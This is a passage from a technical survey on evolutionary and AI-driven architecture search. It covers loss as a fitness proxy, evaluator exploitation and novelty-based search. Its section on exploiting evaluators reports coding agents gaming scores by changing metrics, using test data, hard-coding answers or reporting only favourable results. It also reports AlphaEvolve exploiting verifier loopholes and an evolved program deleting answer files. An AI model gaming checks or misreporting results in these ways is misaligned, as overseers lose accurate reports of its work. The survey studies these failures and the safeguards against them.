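Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied the origin of in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, which shows how much the earlier text improves its predictions. In transformers with two or more layers, this improvement rose abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. An induction head is a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token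 and raises the probability of whatever followed it then. One-layer transformers showed the same jump only when the team changed the architecture so that one layer could combine information from neighbouring tokens.

In-context learning also depends on the training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. In-context learning appeared when the same character tended to recur within a sequence and when there were many rare characters, two properties that natural language shares. Under those conditions, transformers learned in context but recurrent networks of similar size didn't. Later work found in-context learning in a wider range of architectures, so the difference is probably one of degree.

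Nobody tested for in-context learning when it arose, but training rewarded it all along because it lowers the loss on text that repeats names, phrases and formats. That reward can disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks for much longer on similar character data. The ability appeared and then faded as the networks memorized the labels in their weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so a search that scored those networks by loss would have ranked the later ones higher.

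### Evidence that abilities follow loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters trained on the same data. When benchmark scores were plotted against loss, the three sizes fell on roughly the same curve. On several tests, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), every model stayed near chance until its loss dropped to about 2.2, and then improved. That threshold is specific to the training data and tokenizer used. The shared curve matters more because it suggests that a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly have similar abilities when their losses match.

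The relation also holds across developers. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of about −0.95 between average benchmark scores and bits per character in about 30 public models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that base-model perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

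Correlations this high come from comparing very different models. Candidates late in a search are much more alike, so the restricted-range effect described earlier weakens the correlation. If the correlation is 0.95 in a broad group, the same relationship gives 0.52 in a group whose losses have a fifth of the standard deviation, and 0.29 in a group whose losses have a tenth.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant support for using loss in a search over architectures. It studied how loss on training text predicts loss on other tasks. Changing the pretraining data changed that relation a lot, while replacing a transformer with Mamba, a network that reads text through a fixed-size memory, changed it little. Loss is therefore a fairer measure for comparing architectures trained on the same data than for comparing data sets, at least on tasks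 similar to those studied.

### What the OpenAI and Anthropic curves add

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from the company's codebase. A base model has had only the first stage of training, on text prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

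Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the acceleration in loss improvement at four to ten times, depending on the fit, but reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a matching break in trend. If loss and capability moved together, capability should have accelerated too. In a follow-up note, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Progress of that kind can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes.

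The cause of the acceleration is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions doubts about whether the curve accounts for a change of tokenizer, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small. thezvi also points out that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

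Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures from the post, in which a higher capability index is better:

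| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss but ranks third on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated that the index for open-weight models rises 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, about half the 13.3-point annual gain of the best open models.

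These figures are a serious objection to using loss to compare finished products. They matter less in an architecture search, where the designer can give every candidate the same later training. If reinforcement learning improves each design by about the same amount, the ranking by loss still holds. The objection applies again if some architectures benefit more from reinforcement learning than others. That is plausible, because a model that reasons for thousands of tokens has to look back accurately at what it has written. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures can't test this because they don't compare architectures that had the same data and later training.

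### Equal loss with different abilities

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed the problem under controlled conditions in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used simplified data, such as text generated from a known grammar, for which a model can reach the lowest possible loss. Among models that had reached it, larger ones and those trained for longer after the loss stopped improving did better on downstream tasks. Changing the training algorithm also changed downstream performance at the same loss. These differences correlated with flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights shift slightly. Models trained on web text rarely get so close to the minimum, so such ties are less likely in practice. But Tay and colleagues found the same problem in a realistic setting, where three designs had equal pretraining loss and very different SuperGLUE scores.

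A poor loss can mislead as well. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, yet it could be very capable.

### How an average hides a lost ability

Suppose an ability matters for only 1% of tokens. A network that has it gives the right token a probability of 0.9 in those places, which costs 0.15 bits. A network without it gives a probability of 0.05, which costs 4.32 bits. If the first network's average loss over all tokens is 3 bits, then losing the ability entirely raises the average by

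$$0.01 \times (4.32 - 0.15) = 0.042 \text{ bits}$$

or 1.4%. A design without the ability would tie with the first network if it predicted the other 99% of tokens 1.4% better. On a scaling curve with a slope of 0.10, like design P's in the previous section, about 15% more compute would make up the difference. A search that selects on the average will accept such a trade whenever a mutation offers it.

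Recall from the prompt is one such ability. Attention lets a transformer look back at every earlier token, while more efficient designs rely on a fixed-size memory, as linear attention does, or combine earlier tokens through long filters. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) compared 17 models of both types. Tokens that complete a pair already seen in the passage, such as a surname that follows a first name for the second time, were about 6% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between attention and gated convolutions, a common efficient design.

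In that study, a transformer with 125 million parameters had an overall perplexity of 11.0, and Hyena, a convolutional design with 158 million, had 11.6. On the recall tokens, the figures were 2.2 and 5.0, so the transformer typically gave the right token a probability of about 46% and Hyena about 20%. On all other tokens, Hyena was slightly better (12.3 against 12.5). Even a gated convolution with 1.4 billion parameters had worse recall than a transformer with 70 million.

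Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) found a case in which models with lower loss were worse at retrieving information from the prompt. *Repeat After Me* compares Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba models trained on the same text. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at a given size. But when the models were given a list of names and telephone numbers and asked for one of the numbers, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion once the list had 70 or more entries. The paper also proves that a fixed-size memory limits copying. A string of *n* random letters contains about 4.7*n* bits of information, so a network whose memory holds fewer bits can't reproduce every such string.

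### The reply from hybrid architectures

Designers have since combined the two types in hybrids, which use efficient layers in most places and full attention in a few. *Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a hybrid with three efficient layers for every full-attention layer. The model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It scored 84.3 on RULER, a test of retrieval and tracking in long prompts, while a full-attention version trained with the same recipe scored 81.3.

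Combining efficient layers with some full-attention layers can preserve recall, but loss is a poor guide to how many attention layers to keep. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters and varied the proportion of full attention. Language-modelling performance stayed about the same across the proportions, but recall improved substantially as the share of full attention rose, especially up to about one layer in four. The efficient layers that worked best alone were not always the best in a hybrid. An evolutionary search that selected only for low loss would therefore do little to preserve the attention layers, and a speed limit or memory penalty would favour removing them.

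### How often small models pick the better option

The discussion above concerns loss and ability in the same model, but a search also has to predict a large model's ability from a small one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that works for choices of training data. The team trained models on 25 different text collections, at sizes up to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. For pairs of collections, they checked whether the one that gave better benchmark results at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters.

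Comparing small models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection in about 80% of pairs, versus 50% for guessing. This accuracy corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.6 and, if both measures are jointly normal, a Pearson correlation of about 0.81. This is high compared with the proxies in earlier sections. Eight methods that fitted scaling curves to several small sizes did no better for the compute they used than ranking the models at one size.

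When the team replaced the share of correct answers with the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, five benchmarks, including two programming tests, became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target model's compute. A small model may get nearly every programming problem wrong and still give correct programs a higher probability than a worse model does. Like loss, this measure is graded, but it is calculated on text that people care about.

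*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared how widely a benchmark spreads different models apart with how much its score jumps between neighbouring checkpoints of one training run. Decisions based on small models were more reliable on benchmarks where the spread was larger relative to the jumps. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also helped, as did replacing accuracy with a loss-based measure. However, *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that minor changes to the training settings could reverse which data set looked better. Lower learning rates in the small runs made their rankings agree better with those of large, tuned models.

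The 80% figure may be too high for architectures. All the DataDecide models have the same basic design, so the study doesn't capture how the ranking of different designs can change with size, as Tay and colleagues found. Its pairs also include datasets of very different quality, which are easier to rank than the finalists in a search because the finalists are much closer together.

### When loss is adequate, and what to add

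Loss is an adequate fitness measure when the candidates train on the same data, will get the same later training, and store past text in similar ways. These conditions usually hold when tuning an optimizer, a learning-rate schedule, or the width of a transformer's layers. The differences in loss should be larger than those between repeated runs of one design. Designs that split text into tokens differently should be compared by loss per byte.

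Once the search can change a network's memory mechanism, it needs a separate measure of recall. The option that takes the least extra compute is to use the existing validation run to record the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pair, as Arora and colleagues did, and the loss at early and late positions, as Olsson and colleagues did. Telephone-book lookup and copying tests add little compute and can use longer prompts than the validation text contains. A short run of the planned reinforcement learning on the few finalists would show whether some designs gain more from it than others.

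The designer also has to choose how to combine these measures. If recall examples were just added to the validation text, they would have little effect on the average. Setting a minimum recall score prevents the search from sacrificing recall for a slightly better average, while giving recall its own large weight makes any drop in recall reduce fitness much more. Liu, An and colleagues took the second approach in their search for linear-attention designs, in which retrieval made up a third of the fitness.

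Extra tests should supplement the loss rather than replace it, because each test protects an ability that somebody has already identified. Loss also rewards abilities nobody has listed, provided they help predict the text often enough to affect the average loss.

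## Exploiting errors in the evaluator

Proxy gaming is the exploitation of a flaw in the evaluator. For example, if a mistake in a language model's code gives each position access to the next token, the network can reach a prediction loss near zero by copying that token, without learning to predict anything. Almost any search that uses loss as fitness would select this network, yet it couldn't write text, because the next token doesn't exist until the model produces it.

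Proxy gaming can look like luck or like poor transfer, but the three respond differently to further tests:

| Reason for the high score | Same test, new random start | Separately written test of the same ability | Larger run, same evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Advantage mostly disappears | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Strength only at small scale | Remains | Remains | Shrinks or reverses |
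| Flaw in the evaluator | Remains | Disappears | Usually remains |

The ten-minute programs that lost their lead after an hour were good at ten minutes, but the copying network can't predict text at any scale. Repeating the measurement won't reveal this, because the network meets the evaluator's conditions every time. Discarding the oldest candidates removes designs that scored well by luck, but it doesn't remove this mistake, because the copying network's children inherit it.

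### Three cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one, researchers used GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolving changes to their code, to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. Their tests scored whether the numbers in the output were in order, but didn't check that they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

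In another case, the scoring rule was sensible but the simulator was wrong. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. A hook on the aircraft catches a cable, and the software controls the braking pressure. Feldt wanted quick, smooth stops, and the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect programs appeared suspiciously early. They produced forces so large that the number representing them overflowed the computer's storage and rolled over to zero, and the simulator therefore recorded no stress in landings that would have been disastrous.

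A surprising result can also be a good solution. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage, so they evolved a large collection of gaits in advance. They grouped the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and scored them by walking speed within each group. They expected every gait to use at least one foot, but evolution produced one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a real way to walk without using the feet, so it met the goal of the search as well as earning a score.

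Lehman and colleagues' collection of anecdotes shows that evolutionary searches can exploit errors in the evaluator, but not how often they do. They asked for stories on mailing lists and chose a "greatest hits" selection from the 90 they received. They suggest that the variety of the anecdotes shows how common surprises are, but nobody counted the searches that went as planned. Two of their four categories also cover successes, in which solutions exceeded expectations or resembled those in nature.

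### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's verifiers

Search can exploit errors in the evaluator even in mathematics, where the goal is exactly defined. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report a "cheating phenomenon" among the 67 problems on which they tried AlphaEvolve. In the first problem they attempted, the score depended on integrals that the evaluator approximated numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that made the approximation fail and earned impossibly high scores.

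Another loophole arises when a condition has to hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at certain points. Suppose a search has to find a function that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the lowest possible average there. The candidates have the form

$$f(x) = 1 - a \sin^2(k\pi x)$$

where *k* is a whole number from 1 to 20 and *a* is a number from 0 to 100. The lowest value of *f* is 1 − *a* and its average is 1 − *a*/2. The best valid candidates have *a* = 1 and an average of 0.5.

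The evaluator calculates the average correctly but checks for negative values only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With *k* = 10, the sine is zero at all 11 points, so *f* equals 1 there whatever *a* is. The evaluator accepts *a* = 100 and reports an average of −49, although *f* drops to −99 between the points.

Checking 101 points catches that candidate but not every invalid one. With *k* = 20, the lowest points of *f* fall midway between the checked points, so the evaluator still accepts values of *a* up to about 1.11. A reliable fix uses the slope of *f*. The slope is never steeper than *akπ*, and no point is more than 0.005 from a checked one, so *f* can't fall more than 0.005*akπ* below the nearest checked value. If every checked value is at least 0.005*akπ*, *f* can't be negative anywhere.

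| Check for negative values | Accepted candidate with the lowest average | Its average | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 points | *k* = 10, *a* = 100 | −49 | No |
| 101 points | *k* = 20, *a* ≈ 1.11 | 0.45 | No |
| 101 points with the slope margin | *k* = 1, *a* ≈ 0.98 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Algebra (*a* ≤ 1) | Any *k*, *a* = 1 | 0.50 | Yes |

The slope margin would also work if *k* could be any whole number, but the plain 101-point check would fail completely at *k* = 100. The margin rejects a few valid candidates, so the best accepted average is slightly worse than the true optimum.

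Georgiev and colleagues accepted a similar tradeoff when they searched for the largest three-dimensional "sofa" that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They represented the sofa as a cloud of points, moved it in very small steps, and counted only the small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their estimate of 1.84. The best earlier design had an estimated volume of about 1.77.

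A perfect score can also reflect a narrow set of test cases. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team asked for a method that worked on a square grid of any size but scored it only on sizes that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all of those sizes, but one of them gave inconsistent results on others. That program exploited no bug, but rescoring it on the same sizes wouldn't have revealed its failure to generalize.

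### Proxy and gold scores for neural architectures

*Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni et al., 2026) introduced HillClimbBench-CPU, which tests architecture changes with two evaluators. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent tries to improve an architecture from a research paper. The benchmark fixes the data, optimizer and training budget, and trains every candidate from scratch on one processor thread. During the search, the agent sees a proxy score that combines performance on familiar data with performance on a structurally different test. After the search, the benchmark retrains the selected design from five random starts under harder conditions. The average result is the gold score, which the agent never sees while working.

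The team compared two versions of the language model that decides what to investigate next. One was untrained, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning to improve proxy scores on this benchmark and two others. In 100 matched pairs of runs, the trained version had the higher gold score 55 times and the untrained version 45 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time. The average gold score was 0.785 for the trained version and 0.762 for the untrained one. Training on the proxy therefore didn't visibly harm gold performance, and may have helped slightly. Because the comparison is between the two versions' gold scores, it can't show how often an individual proxy gain was false.

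Training directly on the gold result was no better. A version trained only on this benchmark's proxy won 58 of 100 pairs against the untrained model, while one trained on whether the final design passed the gold test won 49. The proxy provided feedback after every investigation, but the gold test provided only one pass-or-fail result per run. The team trained each version only once, so luck may explain the difference.

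In one task, the proxy gave a high score to an invalid design. The agent had to improve a Universal Transformer, a network that applies the same block repeatedly and learns when to stop. The test problem was a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each change according to the states of their neighbours. The trained version had the agent use a rule that read neighbouring cells directly, which raised the proxy score to 0.985. The gold evaluator marked the design invalid and gave it 0. The untrained version kept the original attention block and scored 0.809.

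Samanta and colleagues describe the design as tailored to the proxy evaluator but do not establish why it scored zero on the gold test. The design may have broken the intended rules for the architecture, which would make this proxy gaming, since the proxy rewarded a design that the task didn't allow. Its code may instead have failed under the gold test's conditions, which would be an ordinary bug that the proxy's tests didn't trigger.

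An example from the same study's equation-finding tasks is closer to overfitting. The agent proposed a formula for a chemical reaction that used the largest value in the visible data as a constant. This formula cut the agent's error on those data more than a thousandfold but scored 0 on the gold test, while the untrained version's formula scored 0.9998. The agent had noted beforehand that the constant might not work outside the observed range, but chose the formula with the better proxy score anyway.

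### Which repairs work

Exact verification rules out a class of false results, however many candidates a search tries. It requires a precise statement of the target, which exists for a sphere arrangement but not for general capability. A precise statement can also be wrong. In the GenProg case, proving that the output is always in order wouldn't have helped, because an empty list satisfies that condition. The fix was to add the missing condition.

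Restricting what a candidate can read or change removes its means of exploiting the evaluator. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a quantity that falls as a procedure simplifies a geometric shape. Finding such a quantity would help prove that the procedure always ends. Some early candidates used the number of geometric objects the procedure had created so far. That number rises at every step, so a function that counts down as it rises will always fall, whether or not the shape has become simpler. Bérczi then limited candidates to a fixed list of measurements of the current shape and required identical inputs to give identical outputs.

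File access needs similar limits. In another GenProg experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, an evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers. The evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and to the others in the population. Keeping the answers and the scoring code where candidates cannot access them prevents this. Researchers can also restrict the form of the solution. After the failure with irregular functions, Georgiev and colleagues recommended using only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, a form they used to improve the known bounds on several related problems.

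Hiding the test data prevents a candidate from storing the answers or adapting to particular test examples. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) first gave a coding agent the original code and data for 12 scientific machine-learning tasks. On five tasks, the agent severely gamed the evaluation by reporting only favourable results, using test data to make choices, changing the metric, or writing answers directly into the code. They then built a benchmark of 25 tasks in which agents saw only training and validation data. A separate agent scored the results on hidden data, and another inspected the records for misconduct.

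Under these rules, the auditors flagged none of the runs by four coding agents. They weren't approving everything, since they recognized every known case of cheating from the pilot. If each agent ran each task once, there were 100 runs, and finding no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At least one agent still improved on the best published result in every benchmark, so the safeguards didn't prevent real progress. But after the pilot, Zhong and colleagues also fixed unclear metrics and data splits and used more tasks in the main study, so the difference in cheating can't be attributed to hidden data alone.

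Testing on hidden data doesn't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. The largest gain in that study, 64%, came on a task about electricity flow, partly because the agent added a version of the evaluation metric to its training loss. This is legitimate, and the improvement held on new examples. But the predictions may be no more useful to a grid operator if the metric was poorly chosen.

Independent re-evaluation helps when a candidate relies on a flaw in the scoring code, since a second version written separately is less likely to share that flaw. Rerunning the original code on new inputs is a weaker check, but it catches overfitting to the old ones. In *EPOCH*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) applied this weaker check to programs that an evolutionary system had optimized for speed. They froze the final programs and ran them on 32 unused inputs, without letting the results influence the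 search. Their system kept its average lead over each of four rivals across seven tasks, but it went from ahead to behind on a matrix-factorization task.

The strictest checks often take too long to run on every candidate. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. A search can use the fast verifier for most candidates and the exact one for finalists, but if an exploit has already spread through the population, the exact verifier may reject every finalist. It is safer to run the exact verifier on each new top-scoring candidate before it can become a parent.

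Suspiciously good scores are also worth checking for evaluator errors. Feldt began looking for a bug because good solutions appeared too early. ASI-Arch's 10% limit on improvements in loss catches large leaks of future tokens but misses a network that gains 2% from a partial leak. The team's other check alters later tokens to test for a leak directly, whatever its effect on the score.

### Fixable bugs or an endless supply

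One view is that exploits are ordinary software bugs, which researchers find and fix, improving the evaluator each time. The results of Zhong and colleagues support this, as does the success of step functions in the AlphaEvolve study. Lehman and colleagues also present their anecdotes partly as lessons in overcoming such obstacles.

The opposing view is that a stronger search will always find the next flaw. Bérczi ran about eleven experiments and added harder cases whenever a candidate passed too easily. One evolved function met the required condition on all 71 test shapes, but a counterexample disproved a conjecture based on it. Bérczi expanded the test set to 100 shapes, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found a new function that passed them all. The paper presents the general claim as another conjecture, since passing 100 cases doesn't prove that the function will pass others.

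Which view is right depends on how fast the search grows. In the earlier example of a flaw in one candidate out of 10,000, a search of 10,000 candidates had a 63% chance of including one. If repairs reduce the rate to one in a million, the chance falls to 1%, but it returns to 63% if the search grows to a million candidates. Patching works only if it reduces the rate faster than the search grows. A coding agent that can read the evaluator may also find flaws far more often than random mutation would, so the rate can rise as agents improve. Zhong and colleagues tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have since been replaced by newer ones. The tested models' clean record may not hold for stronger agents, especially ones that can modify their own code.

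If the evaluator accepts only candidates that provably have the desired property, the rate of false acceptances is zero, whatever the size of the search. Architecture search can get close to this for some conditions, such as limits on memory or a ban on seeing future tokens, but not for general capability. Fixing errors in the evaluator can make the score an accurate measure of what the test covers, but selection can still favour designs that are weak on everything the test leaves out.

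## Deceptive objectives and search for novelty

A search can fail even when its evaluator makes no errors and gives the desired design the highest score. This happens when the objective is deceptive and selection removes low-scoring stepping stones, the candidates that later ones could build on to reach the solution. More accurate scoring doesn't help, because the low scores are correct.

### Mazes with dead ends

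*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Each network received the distances to the nearest walls and a rough bearing to the goal, and controlled the robot's turning and speed. The search method, NEAT, starts with tiny networks and adds neurons and connections over generations, so it evolves the architecture and weights together.

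The fitness score was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal, so it could rise only if the robot finished closer to the goal. But the mazes had dead ends that ran towards the goal and stopped at a wall. A robot stuck in one was close to the goal in a straight line, so a mutation that turned it back towards the open route lowered its fitness.

Novelty search ignores the goal and selects robots that do something new. The novelty score of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours seen so far:

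$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th nearest behaviour in the current population or in an archive of past robots. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is its final position, and dist is the squared distance between two final positions.

Suppose the goal is at (10, 0), behind a wall, and earlier robots finished at (0, 0), (7, 0), (8, 0) and (8, 1). With *k* = 3, two new robots would score as follows:

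| Robot | Final position | Distance from the goal | Squared distances to the three nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (9, 0) | 1.0 | 1, 2, 4 | 2.3 |
| Q | (3, 4) | 8.1 | 25, 32, 34 | 30.3 |

A search that selects for closeness breeds from P, which is stuck at the wall, while novelty search breeds from Q, which may be on its way around the wall.

In each generation, the program runs every robot, calculates its novelty and lets the most novel robots reproduce. It also adds any robot above a novelty threshold to the archive, which makes the search less likely to repeat behaviors it has already found. The program uses the goal only to decide when to stop. Lehman and Stanley compared this method with selection for closeness to the goal and with random selection, giving each run up to 250,000 evaluations.

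| Selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Average evaluations needed | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| For novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| For closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. It also failed in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, for which Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019) built their own maze simulator with a simpler controller than NEAT's networks.

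Novelty search doesn't have to try every possible network, because huge numbers of networks take the robot to the same final place. Robots that can't steer soon run out of new places to finish, and after that only a robot that avoids walls can finish somewhere new, so steering evolves even though nobody scored it.

Novelty search also worked on a simulated two-legged robot. The first useful swing of the legs usually ends in a fall, so selecting for distance walked tends to discard it. Novelty search keeps it if the robot falls in a new way. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when distance was the fitness. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with distance as the fitness.

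*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that more ambitious goals are more deceptive, because closeness to a remote goal gives less information about which step to take next. If so, a direct score for general intelligence would be a poor guide early in a search, even if someone could write one.

### MAP-Elites and the best of each kind

Novelty search is poor at refining what it finds. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (Segal and Sipper, 2022) used a maze in which the robot loses points at every step according to its distance from the exit. Selection for reward had trouble getting past an obstacle. Novelty search got around it but then struggled to improve the route, because a slightly faster path to the exit adds little novelty. The paper's method selects part of the population for novelty and the rest for reward, and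 increases the novelty part whenever the best reward stops rising.

Searching for novelty can also waste effort. In *Novelty Search Employed into the Development of Cancer Treatment Simulations*, Tsompanas, Bull and colleagues (2021) added a novelty term to the fitness of simulated drug-delivery designs. Selection on the combined score was often ahead for the first four generations, but selection on the number of surviving cancer cells alone had found better designs by the tenth. The tests were small, with three starting populations of 20 designs.

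MAP-Elites avoids mixing the two aims in one score. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it as a search for the best candidate of every kind:

1. The designer chooses a fitness measure and a few features that define the kinds, such as a robot's height and weight.
2. The program divides each feature into intervals, which produces a grid of cells.
3. It creates some random candidates, measures their fitness and features, and puts each one in the matching cell. If several belong in one cell, it keeps the fittest.
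4. It picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of the occupant, and measures the child.
5. It puts the child in the cell that matches the child's own features if that cell is empty or the child is fitter than the occupant. Otherwise it discards the child. Then it returns to step 4.

Suppose MAP-Elites searches over language models, with cells defined by the number of parameters and the share of layers that use full attention. The best network so far uses full attention in every layer and has a loss of 2.9. A mutation produces a network with no attention and a loss of 3.3. Ordinary selection would probably drop it, but MAP-Elites keeps it if it is the best attention-free network of its size. A later mutation may add a few attention layers and produce a good hybrid, which goes into a third cell.

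In MAP-Elites, a child often belongs in a different cell from its parent, so progress on one kind of design can come from another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2015) in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for the cells than separate searches that each targeted a single cell. This is good evidence that stepping stones help, because the separate searches had clear objectives and still did worse. Mouret and Clune describe the experiments in their own paper as preliminary.

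Mouret (2018) acknowledges in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a very large number of fitness evaluations. This is a serious problem when each evaluation is a training run. Five features with ten intervals each give 100,000 cells, five times the number of networks that Real and colleagues tested in a full-size run of regularized evolution. Noise is also a problem, because a network with one lucky score keeps its cell until another beats that score, whereas regularized evolution would eventually discard the network.

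### POET, which evolves the problems too

Novelty search and MAP-Elites keep the task fixed, which limits what they can discover. POET also evolves the tasks. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang et al., 2019) tests it on a simulated two-legged walker that must cross obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. A short list of numbers describes each course, and each course has its own neural network to control the walker. The networks all have the same architecture, so only their weights change.

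The search starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats three steps. First, it creates new courses by mutating those whose walkers already do well. It keeps a new course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to the most novel ones. When there are more than 20 courses, it removes the oldest. Second, it trains each walker on its own course. Third, it tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

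To test whether direct optimization could solve the same problems, the team trained new networks from scratch, with the same optimizer, on each of five hard courses that POET had created and solved. In five attempts per course, the best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, well below the 230 needed to count a course as solved. The walkers had learned to stop in front of a difficult obstacle to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling.

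The team then tried a direct curriculum, a sequence of courses that starts with flat ground and becomes steadily more like the target. This often succeeded on the easiest of three classes of target but fell well short on the two harder ones. POET solved no courses in the hardest class when the team ran it without moving walkers between courses.

One case shows why these transfers helped. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees, and its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping until it learned to stand. POET moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training.

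These comparisons favour POET in two ways. All the targets were courses that POET had already solved, and POET isn't guaranteed to reach a target chosen in advance. The curriculum also received only as many training steps as POET had used on the target's line of ancestors. POET was training up to 20 walkers at once, and the steps used on other lines didn't count. The experiment therefore shows that a direct curriculum of that length usually fails on hard courses, but it doesn't show that POET takes less total compute.

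The possible courses are also limited, because gaps and stumps have maximum sizes and the walker's body never changes. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, says the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimization.

### Novelty in architecture search

Sinha and Chen (2022), in *Novelty Driven Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search*, used novelty to search for image classifiers in the DARTS space. Their search optimises both for novelty and for accuracy measured with the shared weights of a supernet. An architecture's novelty is its average difference from its *k* nearest neighbours. The difference between two architectures is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct connections that they share. If each has six connections and they share two, they have ten distinct connections between them, so the difference is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

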